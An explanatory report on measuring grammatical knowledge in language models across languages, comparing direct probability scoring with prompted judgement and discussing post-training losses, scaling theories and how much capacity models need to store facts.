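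Two Faroese linguists also rated the 360M models' continuations of partial sentences from news articles and academic papers. On a scale from 0 to 5, vocabulary averaged about 3.9, grammar 3.6 and meaning just under 3. The models wrote mostly valid Faroese words in grammatically plausible sentences that did not make much sense.

The 8B Apertus model didn't get the same extra training as the small models and might have overtaken them if it had, so the comparison doesn't show that size is irrelevant to Faroese grammar. The tests are also imperfect, because Faroese word order is flexible enough that some sentences with a moved verb are grammatical but less common, and a translation can be wrong without being ungrammatical. Still, a 135M model with an English token list and about 95 million tokens of Faroese can get most of these contrasts right.

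### Does accuracy in Quebec French follow the logarithm of size?

The French test *QFrBLiMP* goes well beyond agreement, covering 20 kinds of contrast, such as where to put a pronoun or the two halves of a negation. Besides the logarithmic rise already mentioned, Beauchemin and colleagues report a plateau just below human performance and two contrasts that every model fails, which they attribute to a lack of deep understanding. Their scores for individual models support these conclusions less than one might expect.

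They publish a score for each kind of contrast. The averages in the first column weight these scores by the number of pairs. The "people" are twelve native speakers, and the majority's choice counts as their answer.

| Model (percent correct) | All 1,761 pairs | Orphaned prepositions | Word choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 560M | 85.5 | 20.6 | 62.0 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 87.8 | 28.6 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7 | 42.9 | 69.0 |
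| Qwen2.5-14B | 88.9 | 33.3 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.5 | 60.3 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.4 | 49.2 | 75.2 |
| People | 88.9 | 84.1 | 81.4 |

Accuracy rises slowly with size. The largest model in the table is almost 130 times the size of the smallest and scores 5 points higher, a gain of about 2.4 points per tenfold increase in size. Most of the gain is among the smaller models, with nearly half of it between the two BLOOM models. Qwen2.5 gains less than one point from 7B to 72B, which is about as much as chance could account for. The best models score slightly above the human majority.

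The line that Beauchemin and colleagues fitted through all 77 models looks steeper partly because of which small models they included. One is CamemBERT-large, a French model that, like BERT, fills in missing words. They scored every model with a formula meant for models that instead predict each word from the earlier ones. CamemBERT-large averaged 53.9 percent, close to chance, while the 560M BLOOM model scored over 85 percent. Low scores like this pull down the small-model end of the line, but they don't show that small models know less French.

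#### Two contrasts that every model fails

Orphaned prepositions are prepositions with no noun or pronoun after them. The published example gives "The beam that Michel hit his head against seems very hard" as the correct sentence and "The beam that Michel hit his head against it seems very hard" as the error. But the paper describes the rule as requiring a preposition to have an object, which would make the version with "it" correct. Most of the native speakers chose the intended sentence, but on average only about 70 percent of them agreed with the majority.

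The scoring may also favour the wrong answer here. It averages surprisal over the tokens, so an extra word that is easy to predict can improve a sentence's score. CamemBERT got none of the pairs with orphaned prepositions right, but it got every pair right on one type of island, where the correct sentence in the example has the extra pronoun. A preference for the longer sentence would produce both results. Better models have less extreme scores, but they also do very well on that type of island and badly on orphaned prepositions.

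Qwen2.5-72B answered 15 more pairs correctly than Qwen2.5-7B, and 11 of those pairs tested orphaned prepositions. This one contrast therefore has a large effect on the measured improvement with model size.

The column on word choice covers what Beauchemin and colleagues call lexical semantics. The task is to prefer the officially recommended French word to a borrowed or non-standard one, for instance *toxicomane* to *addict*. These two words mean the same thing, so the task tests knowledge of the Quebec government's recommendations more than knowledge of meaning. A model trained on ordinary web text may well favor *addict*. Qwen2.5-72B did worse on this task than the 7B model, which makes sense if the larger model has learned everyday usage better.

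### How much of grammar is agreement?

Most of the evidence from other languages concerns agreement, which is among the easier parts of grammar for language models. In English, for example, the Goldfish model scored 96.4 percent on agreement, but the 125M model that Kunz trained with the same recipe on one gigabyte of ordinary English scored 75.4 percent on all of BLiMP. A small model in Welsh or Northern Sámi may have equally large gaps in constructions that nobody has tested.

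*MultiBLiMP 1.0* tests agreement, so it cannot cover Chinese or Japanese, whose verbs do not change to match their subjects. Most of its pairs come from Indo-European languages. Tests written for a single language can cover more of its grammar. ZhoBLiMP, for example, includes Chinese classifiers, and similar collections exist for Russian (45 test types) and Dutch (84).

Other tests focus on agreement systems more complicated than matching a verb to its subject. In 2025, Daria Kryvosheieva and Roger Levy wrote minimal pairs for three of them, in Swahili, Basque and Hindi. Swahili sorts its nouns into more than a dozen classes, and the beginning of the verb changes with the class of the subject. "Has fallen" is *kimeanguka* for a book (*kitabu*) but *ameanguka* for a child (*mtoto*). A Basque verb can agree with its subject, direct object and indirect object at once.

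In Hindi, the verb usually agrees with the subject. When someone has completed an action that affects something else, the subject takes the marker *ne*, and the verb agrees with the object instead. In the Hindi for "The boy ate bread", the verb is feminine because the word for bread is feminine. A model that always matched the verb to its subject would get that sentence wrong, even if it did well on the subject agreement pairs in MultiBLiMP, where Llama 3 8B scored 99.3 percent.

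## Does the answer change when a model is asked for its judgement, or has been trained to chat?

Most of the grammar scores so far come from direct scoring, usually of base models. But most people use post-trained chat assistants, and the obvious way to test an assistant's grammar is to ask for its judgement. Direct scoring and prompted judgement can give very different scores for the same model, and different estimates of how much performance improves with model size.

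### The dispute over asking

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (2023), Dentella, Günther and Leivada tested two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3) and an early ChatGPT on 80 English sentences, half of them grammatical, covering eight constructions. They asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for every sentence. Eighty native speakers answered the same question, each for one construction.

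The models answered correctly 57.2 percent of the time, and 74.7 percent of their answers were "yes". Because half the sentences were grammatical, these figures also show how often each model accepted each kind of sentence:

"yes" to grammatical = overall "yes" + accuracy − 50

"yes" to ungrammatical = overall "yes" − accuracy + 50

| Model (percent) | Accuracy | Overall "yes" | "Yes" to grammatical | "Yes" to ungrammatical |
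|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 | 51.0 |
| davinci3 | 55.6 | 89.1 | 94.7 | 83.5 |
| ChatGPT | 57.0 | 75.0 | 82.0 | 68.0 |

All three models accepted grammatical sentences more often than ungrammatical ones, but only by 11 to 18 percentage points. They changed their answer roughly one time in five when a sentence was repeated. People were much better at rejecting ungrammatical sentences, and their answers became steadier with repetition. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the rules.

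Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, questioned the method of asking a model for its judgement. To answer a question about a sentence, a model has to know the grammar, understand the question and put its answer in the right form. For example, researchers can read the probabilities a model gives "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or they can quote the phrase and ask which word is most likely to come next. Both methods would give the same probabilities if the model handled the question perfectly, but it may not.

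One study compared direct scoring with prompting in six models, including three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 (80M, 780M and 3B parameters). Direct scoring nearly always did as well as prompting or better. Models that scored above chance when prompted did better at choosing between two sentences than at judging one alone. The less a task resembled predicting the next word, the less closely the models' answers followed the probabilities they assigned.

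Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a prompt does not prove that a model lacks the grammar. They compared this to the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that this distinction does not excuse models' errors, because people can correct a slip if they have more time, but extra time does not help a model. His argument is weaker for models that write out their reasoning before answering, because the extra steps can correct a mistake.

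#### The reply and the rejoinder

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) returned to the 80 sentences and wrote a partner for each so that they could use direct scoring. Both GPT-3 models scored at or near 100 percent on every construction except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another. For example, "The cake that the boy who the dog chased was delicious" is ungrammatical because it lacks a verb for the boy. People got 47.1 percent of the centre-embedded sentences right, which is no better than chance.

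They also repeated the prompted test with the instruction people had received, to answer C for correct or N for not correct. The GPT-3 models stayed near chance, but the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people. Some of the test's original answers were also doubtful. For example, 43 percent of participants accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the test counts as an error.

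In *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024), the original team objected to replacing single sentences with pairs. The surprisal cut-off that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences classified 60 percent correctly for davinci2 and 58 percent for davinci3, about as accurate as the models' original answers. The team also found that Hu and colleagues had counted a response as the answer C when it continued the test sentence with "I will be meeting with John and Karen C".

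The criticism of the coding is fair, but it does not affect the direct scores. The cut-off result is weak evidence because even in a model with perfect grammar, no cut-off would separate unpaired grammatical sentences well from ungrammatical ones, as explained at the start.

### Do larger chat models judge better?

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, tested whether size would solve the problem by comparing Google's Bard, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, which they describe as having 137 billion, 175 billion and 1.5 trillion parameters. The last figure is an estimate, since OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size when it released the model. They used 40 of the earlier sentences, from four constructions that the older models had trouble with.

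Bard and ChatGPT-3.5 did about equally well. ChatGPT-4 did much better than either, and its 80.3 percent accuracy also beat the human participants' 76.1 percent. Its advantage over people came entirely from grammatical sentences, where it scored 93.5 percent. That implies about 67 percent on ungrammatical ones, where people did better. When a sentence was repeated, ChatGPT-4 changed its answer 12.5 percent of the time, slightly more often than people did (9.6 percent). ChatGPT-4 and people did not differ significantly in accuracy when only the more frequent answer to each sentence was counted.

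Dentella and colleagues concluded that size matters but is unlikely to close the gap alone. Their data can't isolate the effect of size, because the three models also differed in their training text and post-training. They also acknowledge that the sentences had been online for some time before they tested Bard and ChatGPT-4.

They also respond to the objection that prompting is unfair to models, arguing that if models are supposed to handle language as people do, a test that works for people should work for models too. That is a good reply to someone who claims that a model's language ability is like a person's. It is weaker when the question is how much grammar a model has learned, since a model could know the grammar and still be bad at answering questions about it.

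### Where prompting overtakes direct scoring

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compares the two methods in 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. The researchers used 670 sentence pairs from BLiMP and 378 from articles in a linguistics journal. For prompted judgement, they tried eight wordings, some showing both sentences and others only one. When a prompt showed both, they tried each order and averaged the results, so that favouring the first option would not raise or lower a model's score.

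All the models scored above chance with both methods. Direct scoring gave better results for models below 70 billion parameters, and prompting gave better results for models of 70 billion or more. Prompting would therefore appear to underestimate grammatical ability in a study of small models, but not in a study of large ones.

The two methods also tended to fail on different pairs. Song and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

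kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The average kappa was about 0.25. If two methods each got 85 percent of pairs right and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5 percent of pairs. With a kappa of 0.25, they would agree on only about 81 percent.

#### Do the answers report the model's own probabilities?

A large model may answer well because it has some access to its own probabilities. If so, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues tested this on copies of OLMo 2, released by its developers, that had been trained from different random starting points. They used 294 pairs on which the models disagreed.

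A model's prompted answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. They matched its own probabilities no better than this pattern would predict for an identical model. The result held for the largest models and for the simpler task of choosing the next word. Prompted answers therefore contain information about grammar, but there is no sign that models get it by accessing their own probabilities. The researchers note that another setting or a larger closed model might give a different result.

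### Four ways of scoring in 101 languages

Chen and Jumelet (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*. They tested the base and post-trained versions of 23 models, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters, on MultiBLiMP, the agreement test in 101 languages. The models come from six families: Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5, and Cohere's TinyAya, which is a single 3.35B model.

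They scored each model in four ways:

- Direct scoring compares the two sentences on their own.
- An English cue comes before each sentence, such as "The following is a sentence in German", and the comparison is otherwise the same.
- A native cue gives that information in the language itself, as in "Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch".
- Prompted judgement shows both sentences and asks in English which is grammatically correct, with "1" or "2" as the answer.

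They also sorted the languages into four tiers by the amount of text in Common Crawl. Seven languages have more than 100 billion tokens, 38 have 1 to 100 billion, 20 have 10 million to 1 billion, and 36 have fewer. Each language counts equally in the averages, so the nine pairs in Tupinambá count as much as the 770 in English.

Gemma 3 shows how much the scoring method affects the curve.

| Gemma 3 (percent correct) | Base, direct | Base, prompted | Post-trained, direct | Post-trained, prompted |
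|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 77.3 | 49.6 | 68.0 | 54.7 |
| 4B | 81.4 | 60.0 | 74.4 | 65.6 |
| 12B | 83.5 | 65.9 | 77.9 | 72.2 |
| 27B | 84.2 | 73.2 | 79.5 | 74.0 |

In the base models, direct scores rise by about 5 points per tenfold increase in size and prompted scores by more than 16. From 12B to 27B, the direct score rises by less than a point and the prompted score by seven. Performance therefore appears to level off under direct scoring but to keep climbing steeply under prompting.

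Cues helped base models slightly: averaged over the largest model in each family, scores were 81.9 percent without a cue, 83.6 with an English one and 84.0 with a native one. Since the English cue gave most of the benefit on average, identifying the language may be enough. Chen and Jumelet emphasise the native cue, which helped most in languages with little text.

#### Measuring the loss after post-training

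Post-trained models usually did worse than base models on direct scoring. Chen and Jumelet call the loss a "linguistic alignment tax" and express it as a share of the base model's score above chance:

loss = (base score − post-trained score) ÷ (base score − 50)

In Gemma 3 27B, English fell by 3.0 points from 99.2 percent, and Hebrew fell by 7.9 points from 92.2:

English: 3.0 ÷ (99.2 − 50) = 6.1 percent

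Hebrew: 7.9 ÷ (92.2 − 50) = 18.7 percent

By this measure, Hebrew lost three times as much as English. But the English error rate rose almost fivefold, from 0.8 to 3.8 percent, while the Hebrew rate only doubled, from 7.8 to 15.7 percent. The formula works well for measuring how much of a model's ability remains, but it makes losses look small when accuracy starts near 100 percent.

In Gemma 3, larger models lost a smaller share, especially in languages with plenty of text.

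| Text available in the language (percent lost) | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 billion tokens | 23.4 | 7.1 |
| 1 to 100 billion | 33.6 | 9.3 |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 36.9 | 16.1 |
| Less than 10 million | 35.9 | 20.6 |

In the languages with the least text, the loss was 12.0 percent at 12B and 20.6 percent at 27B, but that rise could easily be chance. These figures are also unreliable because the formula exaggerates small differences between scores near 50 percent. If a base model scores 52 percent and the post-trained version 50, the formula gives a loss of 100 percent, although both scores may be due to chance. Chen and Jumelet leave out languages in which the base model scored 50 or less, which avoids dividing by zero but keeps languages in which it scored above 50 by luck. The post-trained version will tend to score lower in those, so the true loss in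 the languages with the least text may be smaller than 20.6 percent.

#### Which families lose the most?

The published losses for the largest model in each family range from 1.4 percent in TinyAya to 30.9 percent in Gemma 4 31B. TinyAya is by far the smallest of the six, so size does not explain the differences between families. Chen and Jumelet attribute them to something about each family, but the developers have not published enough about their post-training to identify it.

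TinyAya's average loss of 1.4 percent is low partly because of how the average is calculated. In the seven languages with the most text, its score fell from 97.6 to 93.2 percent, the second-largest drop of the six models. The average can be that low only if its score improved in some other languages. Where the base score is close to 50, a small improvement counts as a very large negative loss, which pulls the average down. Applying the formula once to each model's average score, instead of to each language separately, gives a steadier comparison.

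| Largest model (percent) | Base, direct | Post-trained, direct | Loss from average scores | Base, prompted | Post-trained, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.6 | 76.1 | 27 | 84.4 | 82.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.2 | 79.5 | 14 | 73.2 | 74.0 |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 76.7 | 74.6 | 8 | 55.0 | 54.8 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 80.4 | 78.1 | 7 | 71.4 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.9 | 79.2 | 5 | 54.5 | 57.3 |
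| Qwen 3.5 35B | 83.5 | 82.4 | 3 | 81.9 | 80.5 |

Gemma 4 still loses the most by far, but Qwen 3.5 now loses the least. Prompted scores vary much more between models than direct scores do. For example, the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 30B have almost the same direct score, but Qwen's prompted score is 17 points higher than Llama's.

In four of the 23 models, all Qwen models between 4B and 14B, the post-trained version did better than the base version on direct scoring. Qwen 3 8B improved by 6 points, mainly because its base version scored unusually low, below the 4B model. A native cue raised that base version's score by almost 10 points, so the low score probably came from how it handled a sentence without context. When both versions received a native cue, the base version scored higher in all 23 models, by 0.6 to 10.5 points.

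#### Have the models lost their grammar?

Chen and Jumelet found that the post-trained version of Gemma 4 31B got 14.5 percent of pairs wrong that the base version had got right. The reverse happened in only 2.9 percent. The base model's preference had usually been weaker in the pairs that changed from right to wrong. Some of these pairs are very simple. The post-trained model preferred "Many details remains to be worked out" to the version with "remain", although no other noun comes between the subject and the verb.

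A model that makes this choice may retain what it learned about agreement. The researchers gave base models plain text but put the sentences for post-trained models inside a chat template, the markers that separate messages in a conversation. The measured loss therefore combines the effects of post-training and the template.

White and Arase give some idea of how much the template matters. In their English tests with common and rare words, they scored sentences directly and also asked the model whether each one was acceptable. They counted a pair as correct if the model gave "yes" a higher probability for the good sentence than for the bad one. This comparison cancels out a general preference for "yes", which the 2023 study by Dentella and colleagues did not do.

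| Model (percent correct) | Direct | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, base | 77.3 | 52.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B, base | 77.4 | 81.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B, post-trained | 58.9 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 74.9 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 75.3 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, post-trained | 76.4 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 77.9 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, post-trained | 73.9 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, base | 76.6 | 85.9 |
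| Qwen2.5-72B, post-trained | 75.2 | 87.2 |

White and Arase describe the direct scores as coming from bare sentences, and Gemma 4 31B still fell by 18.5 points after post-training. The chat template is therefore unlikely to explain all of the model's loss in the multilingual test. But the same post-trained model has the highest yes-or-no score in the table, so it can still tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, even though its probabilities for isolated sentences have become a poor guide to that ability. Training a model for conversation does less to reward predicting sentences that have no context.

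They write that post-training consistently lowers direct scores, but Llama's rose slightly. Its effect on yes-or-no scores seems to depend on size, since it raised the scores of all three large models and lowered that of Qwen2.5-7B. In the base models, the direct scores in this table barely change with size, while the yes-or-no scores rise in all three families. The flat English curve from earlier comparisons is therefore partly a result of direct scoring.

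Post-training can also improve a model's grammar if it rewards grammatical sentences. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026) reports experiments on small models trained on the kind of language children hear. Further training that rewarded grammatical sentences raised their scores on BLiMP and on a similar test based on speech to children. Rewards modelled on caregivers' responses to children did not reliably raise either score.

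### Closed models

The strongest models are closed, meaning their developers sell access but do not release the parameters. Users can usually get the text a model writes but not the probability it would give to a sentence they choose. Hu and Levy report that in 2023 OpenAI withdrew these probabilities from one of its last models to offer them. Beauchemin and colleagues left closed models out of their Quebec French comparison because these probabilities were unavailable.

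Sampling cannot replace the missing probabilities. In the invented example at the start, "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" had a probability of 4.8 × 10⁻¹², so a model would have to write about 200 billion sentences to produce it once on average. Comparing it with the ungrammatical version would take many more. Researchers therefore have to ask closed models for their judgement. Direct scores might underestimate these models' grammar anyway, as they do for Gemma 4, because the models are post-trained.

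*Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports prompted results on BLiMP, including for two closed models. When asked to judge a pair of sentences, models often began by paraphrasing them and lost the detail that mattered. The prompts therefore included a short explanation of the relevant rule with each pair and asked for step-by-step reasoning. With this help, GPT-4o scored 95.2 percent, a Claude Sonnet model 92.7 and a Llama model 88.7.

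The two closed models did better than the individual native speakers in the original BLiMP study, who chose the intended answer 88.6 percent of the time. But the models, unlike the speakers, were given an explanation of the rule. Their scores show that they could apply it, which is more like solving a grammar exercise than making an intuitive judgement. These models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

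Newer closed models may rely on textbook rules too. In Tang and Qu's 2026 check of BLiMP, three recent models mostly chose the official answer on pairs where people did not. Either the models followed the rule each pair was meant to test, or they had seen BLiMP in training. In both cases, a high prompted score would not show that a model's judgements are like a native speaker's.

### What does a prompted judgement measure?

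A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much of the prompted curve comes from grammar. Suppose that a model can use its grammar on some share of the questions and guesses on the rest. That share would be:

share = (prompted score − 50) ÷ (direct score − 50)

When prompted, the Gemma 3 base models use their grammar more often as they get larger, rising from zero at 1B to 32 percent of the time at 4B, 47 percent at 12B and 68 percent at 27B. If the 1B model could use its grammar as often as the 27B model, its prompted score would rise from 49.6 percent to about 68.5. Handling the question better would then account for about 19 of the 24 points between the smallest and largest models, and better grammar for less than 5.

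A model can score poorly when prompted even if it still has its grammatical knowledge. Post-trained Qwen 3 8B scored 50.7 percent when prompted, compared with 70.2 for its base version and 72.1 for the post-trained 14B model, yet its direct score was 78.2. It may have given the same answer to most pairs, whichever sentence was correct. Chen and Jumelet showed each pair in only one order, and a model that always answered "1" would score about 50 percent.

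The calculation gives impossible results for the strongest models. Post-trained Gemma 4 31B does better when prompted than on direct scoring, so it would have to use its grammar on 124 percent of the questions. Prompting must therefore draw on something that the probabilities of isolated sentences do not capture. Large models were presumably trained on grammar books and discussions of common mistakes, and asking about acceptability may also reduce the influence of rare words and odd messages. Song and colleagues found low agreement between the two methods, which fits this explanation.

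Asking a model to judge sentences tests both its grammar and its ability to follow instructions, and the balance between the two changes with model size. A small model may score low only because it can't handle the question. A high score is good evidence of grammatical knowledge, since a model can't reliably pick the right sentence just by following instructions, but some of that knowledge may be the kind found in textbooks.

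## Why might grammar need fewer parameters than facts, and can the two be separated?

Among the 23 released models, scores on memorised facts rose steeply with size while BLiMP scores hardly changed. One possible reason is that a training text contains millions of examples of subject-verb agreement but may mention a particular fact only once. Another is that there are far more facts than rules to store. Grammar and facts might also depend on different parts of the network. All three explanations could be true, but they have different consequences for the idea of a small model that handles language and looks up its facts.

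### Learning the most common skills first

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a mathematical model that assumes predicting text takes many separate skills, from general rules to single facts. In this model, a network has either learned a skill or not, and it learns the most frequently useful skills first.

They also assume that frequency falls off along the list in a regular way. If the skills are in order, the chance that a prediction needs the k-th skill is proportional to (∝) a power of k:

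p(k) ∝ 1 ÷ k^(1 + α)

Here α is a small positive number. A model that has learned the first n skills makes avoidable errors only where it needs a later one. Adding up the probabilities of all the later skills gives the avoidable part of its loss, the average prediction error that training tries to reduce:

avoidable loss ∝ p(n + 1) + p(n + 2) + … ∝ 1 ÷ n^α (approximately)

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a model learns (n) is proportional to its size, and each tenfold increase in size cuts the avoidable loss by the same percentage. Michaud and colleagues measured a scaling exponent (α) of about 0.083 in six Pythia models, so each tenfold increase cuts the avoidable loss by about 17 percent (10^−0.083 ≈ 0.83).

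The example below uses that α and two assumptions made only for illustration: each skill takes 10,000 parameters, and the 1,000 most common skills make up everyday grammar.

| Parameters | Skills learned | Grammar learned | Avoidable loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 100 | 10% | 65% |
| 10M | 1,000 | 100% | 54% |
| 100M | 10,000 | 100% | 44% |
| 1B | 100,000 | 100% | 37% |
| 10B | 1,000,000 | 100% | 30% |

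Models with 10M parameters have fully learned grammar, but the loss keeps falling with size because larger models also learn many rarer skills, each of which matters very little on its own.

The real Pythia models show the same combination. Between 410M and 1.4B parameters, their BLiMP scores rose by only 0.3 points, while the fitted curve for loss fell by about a tenth. Michaud and colleagues also found that the models already predicted many tokens almost perfectly, and that most of the average loss came from tokens they predicted badly. If the easy tokens include most of the tokens determined by grammar, further reductions in loss have to come mainly from other tokens.

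#### Tests of the frequency model

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem of 500 small tasks, some much more common than others. Larger networks solved more of the tasks, roughly in order from most to least common. Each task went from unsolved to solved over a narrow range of network sizes, but the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly.

In real text, predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of at one. That could mean that several skills contribute to each prediction, or that models learn gradually and separate skills do not exist. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that separate skills exist.

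They also took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that seemed to rely on the same parameters. The size of each group should then reflect how often the model uses the corresponding skill. The sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but could also fit others. They didn't sort the groups into grammar and facts, so the explanation of the grammar plateau is plausible but not directly tested.

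The same reasoning applies to the amount of text. If a model needs 1,000 examples to learn a skill, it can learn any skill that appears at least once per 100,000 tokens from 100M tokens of text. Agreement appears much more often than that, but an unusual construction may be too rare to learn, however many parameters the model has. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory to models trained repeatedly on the same text. Further passes add no new rare skills, so model size and the amount of distinct text together limit how much a model can learn. This fits the finding that a few thousand added sentences improved a 124M model's accuracy on constructions it had failed to learn from web text.

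Frequency can't be the full explanation, though. A hundred times as much ordinary text did not help with "It's herself who Maria blamed", apparently because more common patterns favored the wrong answer. In the theory, skills only add up and never interfere with one another. Michaud and colleagues also treat skills as independent, but acknowledge that some probably depend on others.

If so, grammar might come first because other skills build on it. A model can learn little from "The mayor of the town that the river divides is Anna Berg" until it can connect "the mayor" with "is". *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites research in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "domino" model, in which skills are learned one after another at a steady rate, so a rare skill takes no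 longer than a common one once the model starts learning it. The domino model's predictions seem closer to published results on how loss falls with size and training time, though the paper does not claim that it fully describes them. Grammar could therefore settle early either because it is common or because other skills depend on it. If frequency is the cause, very common facts should be as easy to learn as common grammar.

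### How much room do facts take?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information a model can hold. They trained models with 1M to 500M parameters on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. The facts were random, so a model could not infer them from general patterns.

They measured information in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work, and uses one of two pronouns. The place of work follows from the employer, so it adds nothing. Multiplying the numbers of possible dates, cities, universities, subjects, employers and pronouns gives the information per person:

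log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits

Models trained on each fact 1,000 times could store about 2 bits per parameter. This capacity hardly depended on the number or width of the layers, and no model exceeded 2.3 bits per parameter.

These numbers give the size of model needed for a given number of people. Names take up room too. Choosing 10 million names from the 160 million possible ones adds about log₂(160 ÷ 10) = 4 bits per person, so 10 million people require:

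10 million × (47.6 + 4) = 516 million bits

516 million bits ÷ 2 bits per parameter = 258 million parameters

A model would need almost twice as many parameters to store facts about twice as many people, because each person adds new facts. It has to learn the sentence patterns only once. In the main version, the biographies use 50 patterns for each of the six facts, or 300 in all, whether they describe ten thousand people or ten million.

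The experiment builds in this contrast, which is less clear in real languages. Every word has properties that a speaker must learn separately, such as whether a verb has a passive, so in this respect vocabulary resembles a store of facts more than a set of rules. That would explain why rare words lowered scores most in *FreqBLiMP* where the answer depended on a property of one word, and why Pythia's recognition of real words kept improving after its BLiMP score had levelled off.

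#### Does the two-bit estimate hold?

The estimate depends on how often each fact appears in training. With 100 exposures instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter, so less common facts need about twice as many parameters. A fact can appear 1,000 times in fewer than 1,000 passes through the text. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a single pass through a large collection of web pages may repeat the capital of the United States a million times.

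Storing each parameter as an 8-bit number after training did not noticeably reduce capacity, but using 4-bit numbers reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. With enough training, other model designs also reached about 2 bits per parameter, even without the layers that many people consider the main store of facts.

Later work gives similar figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, and suggests an overall range of 2 to 4 bits. It also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that memorising everything in Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

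Allen-Zhu and Li also estimate that a 7B model could hold 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. This estimate is much less certain, because their largest models were about a fourteenth of that size and because it assumes that 20.5 billion words of prose contain less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. They also found that when seven eighths of the training text was junk, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk.

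Storage also helps explain why fact scores rise more slowly than capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li cite a world-knowledge test on which a 7B Llama model scored 48.9 percent and a 70B one scored 63.6 percent. The larger model has ten times the capacity, but its score is less than a third higher. The smaller model probably stored the most common facts, and much of the larger model's extra capacity may hold rarer facts that the test does not cover.

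### Do grammar and facts use different parts of a model?

In people, language relies on brain areas that contribute little to arithmetic or logic. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) looked for a similar division inside five base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

The researchers searched for circuits, which are small sets of connections that are enough for a model to do a particular task. To test a circuit for subject-verb agreement, they gave the model "The keys on the cabinet" but replaced the signals outside the circuit with those from "The key on the cabinet". If the model still preferred "are", the circuit was enough for agreement in that sentence. They kept the smallest circuit they could find that preserved at least 85 percent of the model's performance.

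The five formal tasks included agreement, the choice between "never" and "ever", and the plurals of invented words. The functional tasks included naming capitals and keeping track of which object was in which box. For each pair of circuits, the researchers calculated the fraction of connections in either circuit that appeared in both. The median was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks and 0.11 for both functional and mixed pairs. Circuits for two grammatical tasks therefore overlap little more than other pairs, so grammar does not occupy a region of its own.

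A second measure gave more support for a division between formal and functional tasks. The researchers ran each task using the circuit for another. A formal circuit typically recovered 11 percent of the performance on another formal task, and a functional circuit 14 percent on another functional task. When the circuit and the task were of different types, the figures were 1 and 5 percent. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits worked for them, the formal tasks clustered together. Hanna and colleagues consider this measure informative because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most. But even 11 percent is low, so the formal tasks can't share much machinery.

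The circuits also do not show that grammar needs less of the network. Agreement used only 0.71 percent of the connections on average, compared with 3 percent for remembering the colours of objects. But the circuit for naming capitals was small too. The circuit for completing "Roses are a type of" was large, even though the researchers count that task as formal. A circuit that finds one capital may also be small even if storing thousands of facts takes many parameters.

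Every circuit included all of the model's MLPs, the layers that process each token separately. Some researchers think these layers store the model's facts. Removing them to get rid of the facts would therefore damage the grammar too.

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) had already argued that language models have a dedicated set of language units. They picked out units that respond differently to sentences than to lists of invented words, and found that switching these units off harmed the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues object that this method tends to select the few units with extremely high activity, and that switching those off would disrupt almost anything a model does.

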